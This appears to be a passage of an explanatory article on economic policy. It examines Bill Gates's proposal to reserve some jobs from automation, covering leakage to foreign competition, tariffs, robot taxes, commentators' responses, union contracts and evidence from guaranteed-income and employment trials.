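Foreign automation matters much less for work that has to be done locally. If Japanese care homes use robots, no American caregiver loses a job, and American courts can't send their cases abroad to be decided. Construction is mostly local too, but builders can import parts of a building. The citizenM hotel on the Bowery in New York, which opened in 2018, is built largely from rooms made in a Polish factory. If foreign factories automated such work, a rule that kept robots off American building sites would protect only the jobs still done there.

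Software, manufactured goods and customer support can come from almost anywhere. Suppose an American factory has to employ people at $20 an hour, while a foreign factory uses robots at $10 an hour and pays $2 to ship what they make in that time. If other costs are the same, customers will buy the import because it is $8 cheaper. The American workers lose their jobs anyway, and the country also misses out on the technician jobs and tax revenue that an automated factory would have brought. Reserving these jobs in only one country could therefore leave it worse off than not reserving them at all.

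More generally, let *w* be the hourly cost of the reserved worker, *r* the hourly cost of the foreign robot, and *t* the cost of shipping and tariffs for an hour's output. The reservation can survive foreign competition only if

$$w \le r + t$$

Shipping and tariffs have to add at least $10 with a $10 robot and $16 with a $4 robot, so a government would need to keep raising its tariff as foreign robots got cheaper. This is a serious problem for temporarily protecting manufacturing workers late in their careers, the example Gates gave Axios.

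Services are easier to protect if the rule applies to the customer's location instead of the employer's. A government could require any company that serves its residents to let them speak to a person, wherever the company is based. Two American senators introduced a similar bill in 2025 that would let callers ask for a human agent in the United States. This approach would not work for products such as software or padlocks, because nobody can reliably tell from the finished product whether a person made it.

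### What border measures could do

Climate policy provides the closest evidence on leakage, because a country that makes its factories pay for carbon may drive production abroad. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion compared economic models of the problem in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). On average, the models predicted that for every 100 tonnes of emissions a group of countries cut, emissions elsewhere would rise by 14 tonnes, or by 6 tonnes if importers were also charged for carbon. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan examined actual trade in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019) and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage.

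Leakage would probably be much worse for reserved jobs than for carbon pricing. Carbon was a small part of most European manufacturers' costs, and many received free permits. In Gates's example, the reservation makes labour cost twice as much as the robots a foreign competitor can use. Leakage would be smaller in industries where labour is a small share of costs, but those industries have fewer jobs to protect.

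The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and several other products. A similar charge on automated goods would have to reflect how many hours people would have worked if machines hadn't replaced them. Inspectors can measure a steelworks' emissions, but they could only estimate those hours, and any estimate would depend on which human-run factory they chose for comparison. An import charge also wouldn't help American exporters, who would still have to compete with automated factories in other countries.

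A trade agreement could instead require a minimum amount of human work, much as the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 sets a wage requirement for cars. Under that agreement, a car qualifies for duty-free trade only if at least 40% of its value comes from plants and other operations where workers earn an average of $16 an hour or more. But a carmaker can ignore the wage rule and pay the tariff, which was only 2.5% on cars entering the United States in 2020. A rule on human work would likewise give companies little reason to comply if the tariff were low.

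Tariffs that cover only some countries encourage companies to move production to others. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot documented this for washing machines in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (2020). After the United States put duties on machines from South Korea and Mexico, manufacturers moved production to China. When it put duties on Chinese machines, they moved to Thailand and Vietnam. In 2018 it imposed tariffs on nearly all countries, and Samsung and LG opened American factories. The tariffs created about 1,800 American jobs, but they also raised the price of nearly every washing machine sold, which cost consumers roughly $815,000 a year per job. That is about forty times the $20,000 it costs to keep one of Gates's workers.

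Countries could avoid much of this by agreeing to reserve the same work. Gates wants the countries that host the leading AI developers to start agreeing on norms before competition makes it harder, and he cites the ozone treaties as a model. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and every country eventually joined. But every country needs the ozone layer, and chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. If most countries reserved factory work, any country that stayed out could automate and take their customers. Japan, which has too few workers, would have little reason to keep people in factories when it needs them in its care homes.

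## How Francis Fong and other commentators read the proposal

Francis Fong, an IT and telecoms specialist who often speaks for Hong Kong's technology industry, also worries about countries with looser rules on automation. In September 2026 Fong published *The Human Reserved imperative*, a four-paragraph column in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It calls Gates's framework "visionary" but ends by arguing for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of work or need.

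Fong describes Human Reserved as "job zones" where society restricts automation because human presence has "irreplaceable moral and emotional value". He compares them to wildlife preserves and gives childcare, palliative care and jury service as examples. He objects that a country that restricts automation or taxes computing power on its own may drive capital and talent abroad, and that workers elsewhere will lose their jobs anyway. He also argues that the boundary between technology that assists workers and technology that displaces them is unclear, and that companies may comply in name only. He concludes that taxes on AI should pay for a basic income to support people when employment "inevitably disappears".

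Gates had already asked how to stop companies from cheating and what to do about foreign competitors. Fong's more useful addition is that the boundary is unclear, since the same software can help a clinic treat more patients or let it dismiss half its therapists.

### What the column gets wrong

Fong mentions Gates's moral and emotional reason for reserving jobs but omits the other, which is to keep work for people who are unlikely to find another job. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports both. Even with only the first reason, Fong says governments could "realistically" reserve up to 40% of jobs, particularly in roles that demand empathy. Gates told Axios that 40% was the most he could imagine in a very extreme version, and Fong's examples cover a far smaller share of jobs.

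The omission also weakens his conclusion, which introduces basic income as the answer to job losses, as if Human Reserved offered nothing to people who lose ordinary jobs. But phased reservation is meant for some of those people, and Gates wants his AI tax to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net for the rest.

Fong also gives AI a smaller role in medicine than Gates does. He calls it an "administrative tool", with people as gatekeepers. Gates cites software that looks for strokes in scans, and he wants AI to make medicine much cheaper, which it could hardly do through administrative work alone.

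Gates says only that a robot "shouldn't" tell a patient about an incurable disease. Fong's column improves on this by giving a reason, which is that it would strip the conversation of human dignity. Some patients might find it more dignified to hear the news alone than in front of a stranger, but people can at least debate a stated reason. Fong's change to "wildlife preserve" works less well, because such a preserve exists for the animals inside it and the comparison makes workers sound like an endangered species.

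Redmond Channel Partner reads Gates more closely and covers both grounds. It describes Human Reserved as a defence of human work that holds even after machines become better at it. It also suggests that work may provide something "an income-transfer program cannot". If so, Fong's basic income would not replace part of what Gates wants to protect.

### Critics who doubt the forecast

Fong takes the loss of jobs for granted, but Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. In *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, Pringle (2026) quotes him as saying that more productive companies "don't lay off people, they hire more people", because they want to grow. Huang accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs but disagrees with Gates's tax on robots and tokens. He has an obvious interest, since he sells the chips that AI runs on.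 Like Bessen's example of the textile workers, his argument also holds only while people still do part of the work.

Huang expects the construction of data centres to increase demand for electricians, plumbers and other skilled tradespeople. That raises a problem for Gates's choice of example, because a 55-year-old with one of those skills might need less protection than most people, at least until robots can do the work.

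The American public's view is closer to Gates's. Pringle cites an August 2026 Pew Research survey in which 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades and 5% expected it to add any.

Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, argues that people who invent technology generally fail to predict its effects. Gates's record offers some support, since in 2017 he expected displaced workers to retrain for care and teaching and he has since changed his mind. But the objection also counts against Huang's forecast, so it is a reason to prefer policies that do little harm if the forecast behind them is wrong. Wage insurance is one such policy because it costs little if few people lose earnings, whereas a ban on robots keeps prices up even when jobs are plentiful.

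Economists made more specific objections to Gates's robot tax in 2017. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called it "protectionism against progress" in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*. He warned, as Fong does now, that it would push production offshore. He preferred better training, wage subsidies for the groups in most trouble and possibly public employment. Robert Seamans of New York University said that robots sometimes complement workers, so taxing them could reduce hiring. He based this on the data available at the time, so his view could change if AI has different effects.

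### Employers and unions

Canadian HR Reporter discusses what the proposal means for employers, and its main concern is recruitment. Between early 2025 and early 2026, Canadian vacancies fell for people with less than three years' experience and rose for people with five or more. Rola Helou, who heads Canada's association of human resources professionals, warns that organisations that stop hiring beginners will be "in a crisis in a few years".

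If Helou is right, employers have their own reason to keep hiring young people. But each firm would rather hire workers a competitor has trained, so Helou's warning alone may not change much. A training requirement addresses this more directly than reserving jobs does. Quebec, for example, requires employers with payrolls above C$2 million to spend at least 1% of payroll on training or pay the difference into a public fund.

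American unions have been negotiating their own versions of reserved work for years. After a long strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, so it combines a mixed field with a staffing rule. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bars fully automated terminals.

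These agreements expire after a few years, so both sides have to reconsider them. They also leave the details to people who know the work. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and a contract mainly represents people who already have the job, since graduates who can't get hired have no vote on it.

### How the idea looks from India

In *'Humans Only'*, an article for the Indian magazine Open, Sunny K S separates Gates's two grounds into two tests: whether human involvement is essential to the quality of a service, and whether losing the jobs would do unacceptable harm. The distinction is helpful, but "quality" is not quite Gates's point, because he would keep the robot from delivering the diagnosis even if it did so perfectly.

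India's main employment problem is finding work for new workers. The government's Economic Survey for 2023–24 estimated that the country needed nearly 7.85 million more non-farm jobs every year until 2030. Reserving existing jobs would not help meet that need unless the reserved occupations grow. Many Indians also need cheaper services, so a rule that protected doctors' jobs could prevent families without a doctor from getting medical advice.

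Gates's figures don't fit India well either. Many Indian building labourers earn less than $10 a day, so a robot that costs $10 an hour wouldn't undercut them. Software is a much greater threat, because a company can serve an extra customer in Delhi for about as little as one in Seattle. India might need to worry about its office and call centre workers long before its builders. Gates also expects AI to reach office work first, but his example of a worker to protect is a builder.

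ThePrint calls the proposal "job reservation". In India, "reservation" usually means quotas for historically oppressed castes and tribes. The constitution of 1950 also reserved seats in parliament for these groups for ten years, and parliament has extended the arrangement every decade since. Supporters can reasonably argue that the disadvantage has lasted too. Even so, a government that promised to phase out protection for builders over ten years should expect a similar debate about extending it as the deadline approached.

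### Etzioni's alternative

In GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who objected on economic grounds to reserving jobs, calls Human Reserved Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one". He would tax labour and capital equally and spend the proceeds on retraining and topping up the pay of people who end up in worse jobs. He would also fund more care workers, drop the token tax, and rely on existing regulators instead of waiting for new ones. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration can already rule on AI in diagnosis, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue AI-enabled fraud.

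The package fits the evidence on displaced workers better than a reserved job title does, because it helps people according to what they have lost. Its weakness is funding. If Congress taxed a $200,000 robot at the 7.65% rate employers pay on wages, the government would gain about $12,100 over the robot's five years after the company's tax deduction, or $2,400 a year. A worker on $40,000 who loses a quarter of their pay needs $10,000 a year to make up the loss. Even if each robot replaced only one person, the tax would cover about a quarter of that, with nothing left for retraining or care workers.

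It's also unclear how the tax would apply to AI software. A company that replaces its customer service staff with an AI subscription hasn't bought a robot, and it can deduct the subscription as an ordinary expense, just as it deducted the wages. A tax on the company's equipment would miss this, so Etzioni's version would have to cover AI services or the data centres behind them.

### Whether AI taxes could fund a basic income

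Fong's basic income would need far more money. Paying roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a month each would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output. The net cost would be lower, because higher taxes would recover the payment from people who don't need it.

Suppose robots did all of America's 170.3 million jobs, each for 2,000 hours a year at $10 an hour. Companies would spend $3.4 trillion a year on them. A 10% tax on that spending would raise $341 billion, or about $105 a month for each adult. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would require a 95% tax, or nearly 240% if robots cost $4 an hour.

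Fong's "AI efficiency" tax could instead mean a tax on what companies save by using robots. This would be a more promising source because the saving grows as robots get cheaper. With workers at $20 an hour and robots at $4, the saving would be $5.4 trillion a year, and a 60% tax on it would cover the whole payment. But competition would lead companies to pass much of the saving to customers as lower prices, and that part would not appear in their profits. The government would then have to tax consumption as well as profits.

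Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister, answered Gates in 2017 with *A Tax on Robots?*, in which he argued that nobody can say what income a robot earns. He proposed instead that companies put some of their shares into a public fund, which would pay everyone a dividend. The public would then benefit from automation without tax inspectors having to identify the robots.

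Fong's plan is also hard to reconcile with his own objection. If taxing computing power drives capital abroad, it does so whether the revenue pays for retraining or for a basic income, and a basic income needs a much higher tax. He also wants the tax to preserve jobs by slowing automation, but slowing automation would shrink the tax base.

A basic income would still reach people the other policies miss. Reservation protects people who have jobs, and wage insurance pays people who have lost a job and found another. A 22-year-old who has never had a job would get nothing from either, and young people are the ones whose hiring has fallen.

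### What $1,000 a month did

OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group whose funders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ran the largest American trial of this kind of payment. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes averaging about $30,000. For three years from late 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month without conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

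In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Recipients were two percentage points less likely to be in the workforce and worked about 1.3 hours less a week, which adds up to eight or nine working days a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and didn't end up in better jobs.

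Recipients therefore worked a little less but did not stop working. They had about $9,900 a year more than the comparison group, including the payments but before subtracting their partners' lost earnings. A small fall in work may not matter much for Fong's purposes, since fewer people would be competing for scarce jobs.

The results for wellbeing were more disappointing. Sarah Miller and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that the money reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but this improvement had disappeared by the second. They found no improvement in physical health. The money was still useful, because recipients could spend more on food, rent and helping relatives.

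The trial can't show what a basic income would do for Gates's builder. Its participants were 40 or younger when they joined, and most had jobs. They also knew the payments would end. The builder would lose $40,000 a year and receive $12,000, in a country where many others had also lost their jobs.

Finland ran a trial with people whose situation was closer to the builder's. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept receiving if they found work. They worked about six days more over a year than a comparison group, though a change in the benefit rules for other unemployed people makes this hard to interpret. They also reported more satisfaction with life and less mental strain, but fewer than a third answered the survey.

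### Whether cash can replace what a job provides

Gates says that jobs also give people dignity and social connection. Testing this requires comparing a job with the same amount of money, which Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues did in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They offered some people paid work, gave others the same amount without work, and compared both with a third group. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

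This supports Gates's view quite directly, although people in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill a day. An Austrian study found similar benefits in an ordinary town. From 2020, Gramatneusiedl offered a paid job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022), found that participants gained income and security, as well as more social contact, a stronger sense of being valued and more structure to their days. Marienthal is the part of the town where sociologists studied the closure of a textile factory in the 1930s. Residents borrowed fewer library books after losing their jobs, even though they had more time to read.

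But the Austrian programme created jobs with public money, as Representative Greg Casar's bill would do in the United States if unemployment rose. The programme didn't stop any employer from using a machine. So even if people need work and not just cash, a government can provide work without reserving existing jobs. Created jobs would also be open to young people, while a closed list of late-career builders would exclude them.

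Some of the harm of unemployment may come from other people's expectations. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, and their daily lives hardly changed, but nobody expected them to work any more.

In 2025, Gates took a more relaxed view of life without jobs, telling The Indian Express, "We weren't born to do jobs" (quoted in SlashGear's *You've Been Warned*). If most people came to agree, a basic income might carry no more stigma than a pension does now. Until then, the German result suggests that a displaced 55-year-old might be happier with an early pension than with the same money as unemployment benefit. A 22-year-old can't retire and would probably gain more from one of the jobs in Casar's bill.
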